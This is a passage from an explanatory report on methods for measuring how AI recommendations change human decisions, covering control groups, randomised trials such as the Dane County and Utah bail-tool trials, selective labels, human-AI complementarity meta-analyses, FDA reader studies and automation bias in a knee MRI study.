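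The recommendation also seems to have stopped some officers from changing their minds. Officers abandoned an answer that matched the system's in 21 claims when they saw no recommendation and in only 7 when they saw one. The comparison with the control group shows this effect, but the switch fraction does not.

The same correction works for amounts. If loan officers move 40% of the way to the AI's figure after seeing it, and a control group moves 10% of the way to a figure it never sees, the advice accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points. The correction applies only to averages, because nobody can tell which officers would have moved toward the figure without seeing it.

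Even with a control group, people can still cling to their first answer, or think harder because they had to give one. The result may therefore not apply to an agency that shows the score and the file together.

### Assigning cases at random

A researcher can avoid asking for a first answer by randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that specialists in causal inference typically consider a randomised trial the strongest evidence. With enough cases, the two groups will be similar in everything else, including features that nobody recorded, so a difference in the decisions is an estimate of what the recommendations caused. But because each case has only one decision, the researcher learns the average effect and not which decisions changed.

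Random assignment by case assumes that a recommendation on one case does not affect decisions on others. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, because the same person usually decides cases both with and without recommendations. They model three ways a trial's design could change a judge's responsiveness, which is the probability that the judge follows the tool when it contradicts the judge's own view.

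- Responsiveness rises with the share of cases in which the judge sees the tool, because people prefer one consistent routine.
- It falls as the tool labels more people high-risk, because the judge has limited capacity to act on warnings.
- It falls as the judge sees the tool make more mistakes.

Suppose a benefits officer ignores the score unless it appears on more than 60% of files. A trial that shows it on half the files would detect no influence, but the officer would start using the score once the agency introduced it everywhere. Learning can also bias the trial. An officer who notices that the system always flags missing payslips may start checking payslips in every file. Decisions on files with and without the score then become more alike, and the trial underestimates the system's influence.

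Raji and Liu derive these patterns from psychology and test their consequences in simulations, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. They suggest randomising at two levels, as economists already do. An agency could randomly assign each officer to see the score on 25%, 50% or 90% of their files, then randomly choose which files show it. If officers respond more strongly to the score when they see it more often, a trial at 50% would underestimate the effect of showing it on every file.

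Alternatively, the agency could assign each officer to work either with or without the system on all files. This stops a recommendation on one file from affecting the same officer's unaided decisions on others, but officers differ in strictness, so the agency needs many of them.

### Judging the same cases twice

Researchers can also have the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI, some time apart, as some have done with radiologists. Differences between people and between cases then cancel out. However, people are inconsistent, so some decisions will change for reasons unrelated to the AI.

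Suppose officers decide 100 claims without the score in March and the same claims with it in April. They change 18 decisions, 15 towards the system's recommendation and 3 away from it. Other officers decide the claims twice without the score and change 11 decisions, 6 towards the hidden recommendation and 5 away from it. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 12 claims in the first group and by 1 in the second, where the rise was due to chance or drift, so the estimated effect of the score is 11 percentage points. It would be wrong to report that "the AI changed 18% of decisions", because officers also changed 11% of their decisions without seeing the score.

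The order in which officers work with and without the AI also affects the comparison. Suppose a month's practice makes officers 4 percentage points more accurate, and the AI adds 6 points. Officers who start without the AI will seem to gain 10 points from it, because they have also had more practice by then. Officers who start with the AI will seem to gain only 2. If half the officers follow each order, the average gain will be 6 points, which is the AI's actual effect.

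Balancing the order does not remove the effect of memory. Officers who start with the AI may remember its answer to an unusual claim, and their later "unaided" decision will reflect it. Leaving a longer gap between sessions and shuffling the files reduce this risk. A researcher who still suspects that memory affected the results can use the first session alone and compare officers who started with the AI to those who started without it. If officers were randomly assigned to start with or without the AI, this comparison is an ordinary randomised experiment.

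### Varying the advice on past cases

A researcher can also change the recommendation instead of removing it. Suppose officers review 200 closed files, and the researcher randomly assigns each officer to see "stop", "pay" or no recommendation on each file. They stop 58% of claims marked "stop", 26% of those marked "pay" and 34% of those with no recommendation. A "stop" recommendation therefore raises the rate by 24 percentage points, while "pay" lowers it by only 8. Without the files that had no recommendation, the researcher would have seen only a 32-point difference between "stop" and "pay", and could not have told that officers respond more to "stop".

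This design measures how much the content of the advice changes officers' decisions. But for some of these claims, a working system would never recommend "stop". Officers who see that advice on an obviously honest claim may conclude that the system is broken and ignore it from then on. Raji and Liu's third model describes this loss of trust. The researcher can reduce the problem by varying the advice only on files where either recommendation would be plausible. Officers should also not review files they handled themselves, since they may remember the outcome. And because they know that no claimant will lose money, they may check less carefully than usual.

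### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

An agency that can't run an experiment may still be able to estimate the recommendation's effect from its log, using a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the system recommends stopping a claim when its score reaches 70. Claims that score 69 and 70 are nearly the same, but only those that score 70 get the recommendation. If officers stop 31% of claims that score 68 or 69 and 52% of those that score 70 or 71, the rate jumps by 21 percentage points. Part of this jump reflects the slightly higher risk. If the stopping rate elsewhere rises by one percentage point for each point of score, the score difference accounts for about 2 of the 21 percentage points and the recommendation for about 19.

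The estimate applies only to claims near the cut-off. These are often the hardest to judge, so officers may follow the recommendation more readily than on clear cases. Widening the range of scores gives more data but makes the claims on either side of the cut-off less alike. In this example, comparing scores in the 60s with scores in the 70s would add about 10 points of difference in risk.

The comparison fails if something else also changes at 70. For example, if a supervisor must approve payment of every flagged claim, the jump measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the extra paperwork. The comparison also fails if staff can correct a claimant's data to bring a score of 70 down to 69. If officers see the score itself, they may treat a 69 with almost as much suspicion as a 70, so the jump measures only the effect of the recommendation beyond that of the score.

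Comparing decisions before and after an agency introduces a system is easier, but it attributes the effects of every other change in that period to the system. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. Its authors rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

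### When the "no AI" group uses AI

Most of these designs need decisions made without AI, but an officer who can't see the agency's system may still paste the facts of a claim into a chatbot before recording an initial judgment. Suppose officers who use no AI agree with the agency's system on 70% of claims, officers who consult a chatbot agree with it on 80%, and officers who see the system's recommendation agree with it on 85%. If half of the comparison group secretly uses a chatbot, the group's agreement rate will be 75%, and the researcher will estimate the system's effect at 10 percentage points instead of 15.

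In a judge-advisor experiment, the same habit brings officers' initial judgments closer to the recommendations, so there are fewer disagreements. In the remaining disagreements, the officer already has a second opinion against the system, so the switch fraction may fall even though officers are relying on AI more than before.

A researcher who wants a "human alone" comparison can block chatbots, or check for their use by recording the screen or asking participants afterwards, although people may not admit to breaking a rule. An agency deciding whether to buy a system may reasonably leave chatbots available, to learn what the system would add to the way staff work now. The report should then call the comparison "usual practice", not "human alone". Hiding the score for a week also doesn't produce a "human alone" comparison if officers have used the agency's system for years, because they will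 still remember what it tends to flag.

### The Dane County bail trial

Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues tested a risk tool in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At these hearings, held shortly after arrest, a court commissioner (called the judge in the statistical papers) chooses between two main options. A signature bond releases the arrestee on a signed promise to return to court, with no payment, while cash bail requires the arrestee to deposit money before release.

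The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), predicts whether someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report* explains that it uses criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A second formula combines these predictions with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The PSA is a simple points system, not a modern AI model, but the study design would work for either.

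In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered each case in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting history if the number was even, and nothing from the tool if it was odd. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. In every case the judge had a police affidavit about the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrestee's job, family or record.

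Staff calculated a recommendation even when the judge did not see it, so the researchers could measure how often the judge's decisions matched it anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 arrests used to calculate the percentages below.

| | Tool hidden (943 cases) | Tool shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
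| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases when shown its recommendation and in 69.9% when not, so showing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (95% interval about 1.7 to 9.6). Much of the agreement without the tool is unsurprising, because both favoured signature bonds and would have matched in about 57% of cases by chance. An auditor who had only the cases with the tool might wrongly conclude that the judge relied on it heavily.

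Dyevre and Shahvaroughi confuse the two quantities in an otherwise careful review. They write that judges who had the tool "follow PSA recommendations 70% of the time", but 70% is the agreement rate when the judge could not see the recommendations.

### Why 5.6 points is a net figure

The judge set cash bail more often where the tool recommended it and less often where it did not. The two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail hardly changed, which is why the first analysis of the trial found little effect on the judge's decisions. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would have missed both shifts. Each shift is less certain than the combined 5.6 points because it is estimated from fewer cases.

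The 5.6 points can also be the net result of changes in opposite directions. If the printout moved the judge towards the recommendation in 8% of cases and away from it in 2.4%, agreement would rise by 5.6 points, although 10.4% of decisions had changed. A judge might move away from a recommendation of cash bail because the printout shows that it rests on one old conviction.

The two agreement rates limit how large these movements can be. When the tool was hidden, the judge disagreed with it in 30.1% of cases, so at most 30.1% of decisions could have moved towards it. In that extreme case, 24.5% must have moved away to leave a net rise of 5.6 points. The share of decisions that changed could therefore be anywhere from 5.6% to 54.6%. The upper end is implausible, but random assignment alone can't rule it out.

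Whatever the true figure, the tool did not cause most of the agreement. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% of the time with it, so at least 45.4% of decisions would have matched either way. That means at least 60% of the agreements with the printout would have happened without it.

### Selective labels

To test whether the tool improved decisions, the researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, or set cash bail for someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. They repeated the analysis for missed court dates and for violent crime.

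The researchers can count the first error but not the second, because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank that refuses a loan likewise never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An auditor can't assume that people given cash bail would have behaved like people with the same score who got signature bonds, because the judge may have spotted a danger that the score leaves out.

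Random assignment avoids the problem for one comparison. Let S be the share of arrestees who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody knows S, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, after which the researchers observe no new crime, or unnecessary cash bail. The share with unnecessary bail is therefore S minus the share with a signature bond and no new crime. S cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's share of unnecessary bail from the other's.

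The counts in Imai and colleagues' first analysis show how this works for new crimes.

| | Tool hidden | Tool shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | S − 52.4% | S − 53.1% | −0.7 |
| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −1.7 (before rounding) |

Unnecessary bail fell from 17.6% to 16.9% if S is 70%, and from 12.6% to 11.9% if S is 65%, a drop of 0.7 percentage points in both cases. The researchers can't say how often the judge was wrong in either group, but they can estimate how much the error rate changed.

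The 1.7-point improvement could easily be due to chance. A simple 95% interval around it runs from about 9 points fewer errors to 5.5 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used slightly updated data and adjusted for the arrestees' characteristics, found no significant change in the error rate for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. The tool may still have affected accuracy, since the simple interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

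The two errors need not count equally. Ben-Michael and colleagues give unnecessary bail a weight, w, relative to a missed crime:

change in the cost of errors = change in missed crimes + w × change in unnecessary bail

With w = 0.5, the result is −1.1 + 0.5 × (−0.7), or about −1.4 points. With w = 2, it is −2.4. The data do not determine the weight, which depends on how a community values liberty and safety.

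The method also assumes that the printout affects an arrestee's behaviour only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if an arrestee learned of a high-risk score and behaved differently as a result. That is a fair concern in Dane County, because the prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the printout. For the same reason, the trial measures the effect of bringing the tool into the hearing, which may include its effect on the lawyers' arguments.

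No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. Where the judge gave a signature bond and the tool recommended cash bail, they could see who committed a crime. With the tool hidden, the judge set cash bail against its advice in 89 cases. The researchers couldn't see how many of those defendants would have offended on a signature bond, so they allowed for any number from none to all 89. They still found that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. They preferred the judge to the tool alone if unnecessary bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Llama 3, a language model given the same information as the tool, also imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge.

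### The final results and a second trial

These figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The journal version of the analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), still uses these interim data. It counts only each person's first arrest, partly to make it more plausible that one case does not affect another. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) gives another reason. People enter the trial again only if police rearrest them, and the judge's earlier decision may have affected whether that happened. Raji and Liu's objection still applies because the same judge decided cases with and without the tool, although Ben-Michael and colleagues cite an earlier check that found no sign of spillovers between cases.

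The final results cover all hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with a two-year follow-up. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the tool's recommendations. For example, among arrestees with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. But the share of arrestees who committed a new crime did not differ significantly between the group with the tool (28%) and the group without it (27%). Nor were there significant changes in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

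Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The tool did not separate high-risk from low-risk arrestees well in Dane County, and bail itself seems to have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not under cash bail. If the tool changed 6% of decisions, and 5% of the people affected respond to bail, new crime would change by at most 0.3 percentage points. A trial of this size could not detect that change, so the crime figures are weak evidence about whether the tool helped the judge recognise risk.

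Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that the trial was ending and that staff would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. County records from after that date can show how often commissioners agree with the tool, but they have no randomised group without it for comparison.

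A later trial of the same tool in four Utah counties found a similar effect from a very different baseline. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analyse 9,855 first arrests there. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the trial randomised whether the judge saw the tool for each defendant. Showing judges the tool raised their agreement with it from about 42% to 48%.

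| | Agreement, tool hidden | Agreement, tool shown | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 69.9% | 75.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 6 points |

The tool's net effect on agreement was about the same in Dane County and Utah. Looking only at the cases with the tool would suggest that the Dane County judge relied on it much more than the Utah judges did, because Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool and often required cash bail where it recommended release.

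In Utah, the tool made judges more lenient overall, raising the share of defendants released without bail from about 18% to 24%. When it recommended against release without bail, their decisions barely changed.

Whether this was an improvement depends on what counts as a good decision. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many different weights for the harm of cash bail and the harm of new crime. The more weight they gave to the harm of bail, the more often the results favoured decisions made with the tool, and under some combinations of weights the data were inconclusive. They also allow the judgment to depend on what bail would achieve. Requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway is a worse decision than requiring it from someone who would otherwise offend, even though neither commits a crime once bail is required.

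## Accuracy gained from machine aid

Decisions about medical images are easier to score than those in the bail trials, where researchers could not find out how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Surgery, a biopsy or a later scan often reveals what the patient had, so researchers can measure the accuracy gain directly. If radiologists are right on 80% of scans without the AI and 86% with it, the gain is six percentage points.

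A gain over the person alone does not show that the person and the AI should work together. If the AI in this example is right on 90% of scans by itself, the hospital would make fewer mistakes by letting it decide alone.

### The person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people did several tasks with the same kind of AI help. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks shown here.

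| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying bird images |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over the person alone | +14 points | +9 points |
| Gain over the AI alone | −4 points | +17 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | +9 points |

The AI raised people's accuracy more on the hotel reviews than on the birds. But on the reviews, people would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the AI's answer. Only the bird task shows complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

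The right baseline depends on the realistic alternative. If the law requires a person to decide, an agency should compare its staff's accuracy with and without the system. If the agency could automate the decision, it also needs to know how accurate the AI is alone. A supplier who claims that people and the AI complement each other has to show that the two together are more accurate than either alone.

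*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to use the same AI, in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing the AI's advice to one person, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

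Advice also takes up experts' time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a judgment only when it contradicts that judgment, and that experts then have to resolve the contradiction. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, officers and the system disagreed 300 times, and the advice led to 90 more correct decisions. If each disagreement takes ten minutes to resolve, the agency spends 50 hours on them, or about 33 minutes per additional correct decision.

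Wolczynski and colleagues also argue that a less accurate AI can be the better advisor. Suppose an expert is right on all of 500 routine scans and half of 500 difficult ones, or 75% overall. One AI is right on every routine scan and 60% of the difficult ones, or 80% overall. Another is right on 40% of the routine scans and 90% of the difficult ones, or 65% overall. If the expert follows the AI only on difficult scans, the more accurate AI raises the expert's accuracy to 80% and the less accurate one to 95%.

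The better-of-the-two baseline can be slightly too demanding when the person and the AI are about equally good. Suppose both are truly right on 75% of cases, but a small test measures each with a standard error of three percentage points. The higher of the two scores will average about 76.7% by chance, so a combination that is also right on 75% of cases will seem about 1.7 points worse than the baseline.

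### Two meta-analyses and two opposite results

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it expressed each difference in standard deviations. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations is 6.4 points.

Across the same experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The first figure would support a claim that AI helps people, and the second a claim that combining people with AI makes decisions worse.

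Whether people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone depended strongly on which one that was. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

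The same team has since built a system of AI agents that searches for new studies and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results for generative AI from a set of papers that hardly overlaps with the earlier set.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
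| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the newer analysis measured the AI alone, so most cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI's performance. The pooled figures also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that studies with disappointing results are missing. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the combination's loss against the better of the person or the AI alone to 0.20.

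Participants in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Researchers told any participants the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. When participants got the AI's explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though this estimate is uncertain. No study varied the feedback at random, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference. A benefits officer who never hears how investigations ended is in much the same position as the participants without feedback.

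### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, and the mix of the two depends on how common the disease is. Medical researchers therefore usually report two rates: sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the reader correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the reader correctly clears. In this invented example, an AI helps readers find torn knee ligaments but also causes some false alarms.

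| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | +10 points |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% | −2 points |
| Accuracy if half the patients have a tear | 85% | 89% | +4 points |
| Accuracy if 10% of patients have a tear | 89% | 88.2% | −0.8 points |

The readers behave the same way in the last two rows, but accuracy rises in one and falls in the other. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have a tear, the AI leads to 10 more correct detections and 18 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a missed tear does lasting damage and a false alarm means only another examination, although the AI would look harmful if judged by the accuracy gain alone.

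Readers could produce the same pattern without better information, just by calling more scans positive. The area under the curve (AUC) helps distinguish greater skill from a greater willingness to do this. Each reader rates how suspicious every scan looks, perhaps from 0 to 100. The researcher calculates sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off, then plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity). The area under this curve is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher rating than a random patient without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Lowering the cut-off moves a reader along the curve but doesn't change the area.

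However, the AUC can rise without any decision changing. Suppose a reader rates two torn ligaments 60 and 40, and two healthy ones 50 and 30. The torn ligament has the higher rating in three of the four pairs of one torn and one healthy ligament, so the AUC is 0.75. With the AI's help, the reader lowers the 50 to 35, and the AUC rises to 1. But if the reader diagnoses a tear only when the rating is above 55, the diagnoses stay the same, and the reader still misses the tear rated 40.

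### Reader studies and what the FDA asks for

The best-established regulated use of accuracy gain is in medical imaging. US regulations require makers of "medical image analyzers", software that marks suspicious areas on images such as mammograms, to show that the software improves the performance of the people who read the images. Showing that the software is accurate on its own is not enough. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's recommendations for testing this software. They are not binding and do not cover software that only diagnoses or prioritises cases.

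To test AI software that clinicians use while reading cases, companies typically run a multi-reader multi-case study, in which many clinicians read many cases with and without the AI.

1. The company collects cases that it did not use to develop the software, and establishes a reference standard for each.
2. It recruits readers who resemble the clinicians who will use the product, and trains them.
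3. Each reader reads half the cases with the AI and half without it, in random order.
4. After at least four weeks, so that memories fade, each reader reads all the cases again with the conditions swapped.
5. Statisticians compare the two sets of readings, following a plan that they fixed in advance.

If clinicians will consult the software only after their own reading, the company can show its output right after the unaided reading. This design resembles a judge-advisor experiment and shares some of its problems. The second look gives readers more time with each case. Readers may also hold back on the unaided reading because they know help is coming, which makes the AI look more useful. The FDA suggests withholding the AI's output on a random share of cases and telling readers that it is withheld only after they have committed to an answer.

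The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Readers should make an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, so that researchers do not have to infer it from a rating.

Software that detects a rare disease is hard to test on ordinary patients. If five in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a company needs to screen about 20,000 people to get 100 cancer cases. The FDA therefore lets companies add cases with the disease, or unusually difficult ones. But readers who notice how common the disease is in the test may become more willing to report it, and an AI that helps most with difficult cases will show a larger gain than it would in a clinic. The FDA advises against choosing the added cases based on how the software performs on them.

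In April 2026, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey quotes the agency's view that clearance for one device may not show that its maker is proficient in the processes used to develop it.

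### Why 2,000 readings are not 2,000 independent results

Ten readers who each read 200 cases in both conditions provide 2,000 comparisons. But some readers benefit from the AI more than others, and some cases benefit more than others. Another ten readers or another 200 cases would give a different average gain. The uncertainty has three parts:

variance of the average gain = reader variance / readers + case variance / cases + remaining variance / comparisons

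Suppose the average gain is five percentage points, and the standard deviations are 6 points between readers, 30 between cases and 40 for everything else. With 10 readers and 200 cases, the variance of the average gain is 36/10 + 900/200 + 1,600/2,000 = 8.9, so the standard error is about 3 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 10.8, which includes zero. An analyst who treated the 2,000 comparisons as independent would report an interval from 2.8 to 7.2 and conclude that the AI clearly helps.

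Doubling the readers to 20 would narrow the margin of error from 5.8 to 5.1 points, and doubling the cases to 400 instead would narrow it to 4.9. With 200 cases, no number of readers could bring it below about 4.2. The FDA asks for intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases, and for uncertainty in the reference standard where that matters.

### When the reference standard favours the AI

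Errors in the reference standard can distort the measured gain from AI, even when readers with and without the AI are scored against the same standard. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong at random in a task with two possible answers. If readers' true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% with the AI, their measured accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, so the measured gain is eight points instead of ten.

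If the expert panel that decides the correct answers has seen the AI's output, it can bias the result in the AI's favour. Suppose the unaided reader and the AI disagree on 200 of 1,000 scans, and each is right on half of those. With the AI's help, the reader switches to its answer on 100 of the 200. Fifty switches correct a mistake and 50 introduce one, so the true gain is zero. But if seeing the AI's output leads the panel to side with it on 70% of the disagreements, about 70 switches will count as improvements and 30 as mistakes, and the measured gain will be four percentage points.

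The same thing can happen if the experts who set the reference standard also labelled the AI's training data. They may call borderline damage a tear when specialists elsewhere would not. The AI will then do the same, and readers who follow it will match the experts' answers more often. The study will record this as greater accuracy even if the ligaments were intact.

Surgery or a biopsy can provide a more independent answer, but only for patients who had one. Those patients usually had worrying scans, so scoring readers on them alone would leave out many of the people readers cleared, correctly or not. This is another form of the selective labels problem. Researchers often use surgical findings where they exist and a panel for everyone else. The FDA says panel members should not also be readers in the study. An auditor should also ask whether panel members saw the AI's output and whether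 they or close colleagues labelled its training data.

### The knee study behind the 45.5% figure

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on legal liability and human oversight, cites a finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. Bauer presents this as the kind of failure that Article 14 of the EU AI Act anticipates. The figure comes from a 2023 study of torn knee ligaments in which AI assistance made the clinicians much more accurate.

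Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 MRI scans with and without an AI, in random order. The sessions were 14 days apart, half the gap that the FDA recommends. The reference standard was the diagnosis after surgery or, for patients who had no operation, the judgment of three senior specialists who used the patient's history, examination and scan. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

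| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 40 clinicians | 87.2% | 96.4% |
| Sports medicine experts (9) | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Sports medicine trainees (16) | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Other orthopaedic clinicians (15) | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 86.8% | 97.4% |
| Time per scan | 14.0 seconds | 9.4 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The rise in sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.135). The clinicians answered a single question about each scan and had no patient to examine, so the gain in practice could differ.

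Across the 8,000 pairs of readings, the clinicians made about 1,020 errors without the AI and 290 with it. In 833 pairs, a clinician who was wrong alone was right after seeing the AI's correct advice. In 132, a clinician who was right alone was wrong after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers called these cases automation bias, and they made up 45.5% of the 290 errors made with the AI.

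The percentage is high partly because the AI removed so many other errors. If it had also removed the remaining 158, the clinicians would have been more accurate, but automation bias would have accounted for 100% of their errors. The 132 cases of automation bias make up 1.7% of all pairs, and about 24% of the pairs in which the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it.

The AI also may not have caused all 132 errors. Clinicians sometimes read the same scan differently two weeks apart, and the study had no group that read the scans twice without the AI. In about 64 pairs, a clinician changed the other way, from a wrong diagnosis without the AI to a right one despite its wrong advice. Subtracting these leaves a net loss of about 68 correct diagnoses on the scans that the AI got wrong.

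The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Before the test, the researchers had warned everyone that the AI's low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable, yet it displayed a confidence of only 25% in many of the misleading cases.

The researchers then estimated that withholding the system's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would reduce misleading cases from 132 to 77, corrections from 833 to 806, and total errors from 290 to 265. They used the same readings to choose the scans and to estimate the benefit, so it may be smaller on new scans. Simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* suggest that withholding poor predictions helps when people are more accurate than the AI, but not when the AI is more accurate.

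### What an average gain can hide

The knee study's average gain of 9.2 percentage points combines a large benefit with a large harm. The published percentages imply these results.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (91% of readings) | 88% | 99% | +11 points |
| AI wrong (9% of readings) | 77% | 67% | −10 points |

The AI was wrong on only about 18 scans, so the size of the harm is uncertain. The same pattern appears in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed for *Beyond AI advice*. Their results imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, which gives an average gain of about three points. If it had been right in only 49% and people had responded in the same way, the improvements and new mistakes would have cancelled out,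 as they did in the earlier example of Office B.

A positive gain can also come from copying a better AI. In the knee study, the AI alone was right on about 91% of scans. The orthopaedic clinicians without sports medicine training were right on 79.0% by themselves, so they could have made 12 points of their 16.5-point gain by accepting every AI diagnosis. The sports medicine experts would have lost about 5.5 points that way. Chances to gain by copying are probably common, since Moraes de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* that AI alone now roughly matches radiologists at diagnosing these tears.

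Someone who copies the AI provides no oversight, however much their accuracy improves. For example, two readers who are each right on 80% of cases alone would each reach 90% by copying an AI that is right on 90%, but neither would catch any of its errors.

| | Reader who copies | Reader who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted, out of 900 | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong AI answers corrected, out of 100 | 0 | 50 |
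| Accuracy with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy gain | 10 points | 10 points |
| Accuracy if the AI falls to 70% | 70% | 81% |

Both readers gain the same amount of accuracy from the AI before it deteriorates. The last row shows their results afterward, assuming that they keep treating right and wrong answers as before. The reader who copies is then ten points less accurate than with no AI, while the reader who checks is still slightly more accurate.

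Article 14 is about catching the AI's errors. In the knee study, clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of the readings where the AI was wrong. That is much better than one would infer from the 45.5% figure, but they would have been right in 77% of those readings without seeing the AI's answer.

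## When the person and the AI draw on the same information

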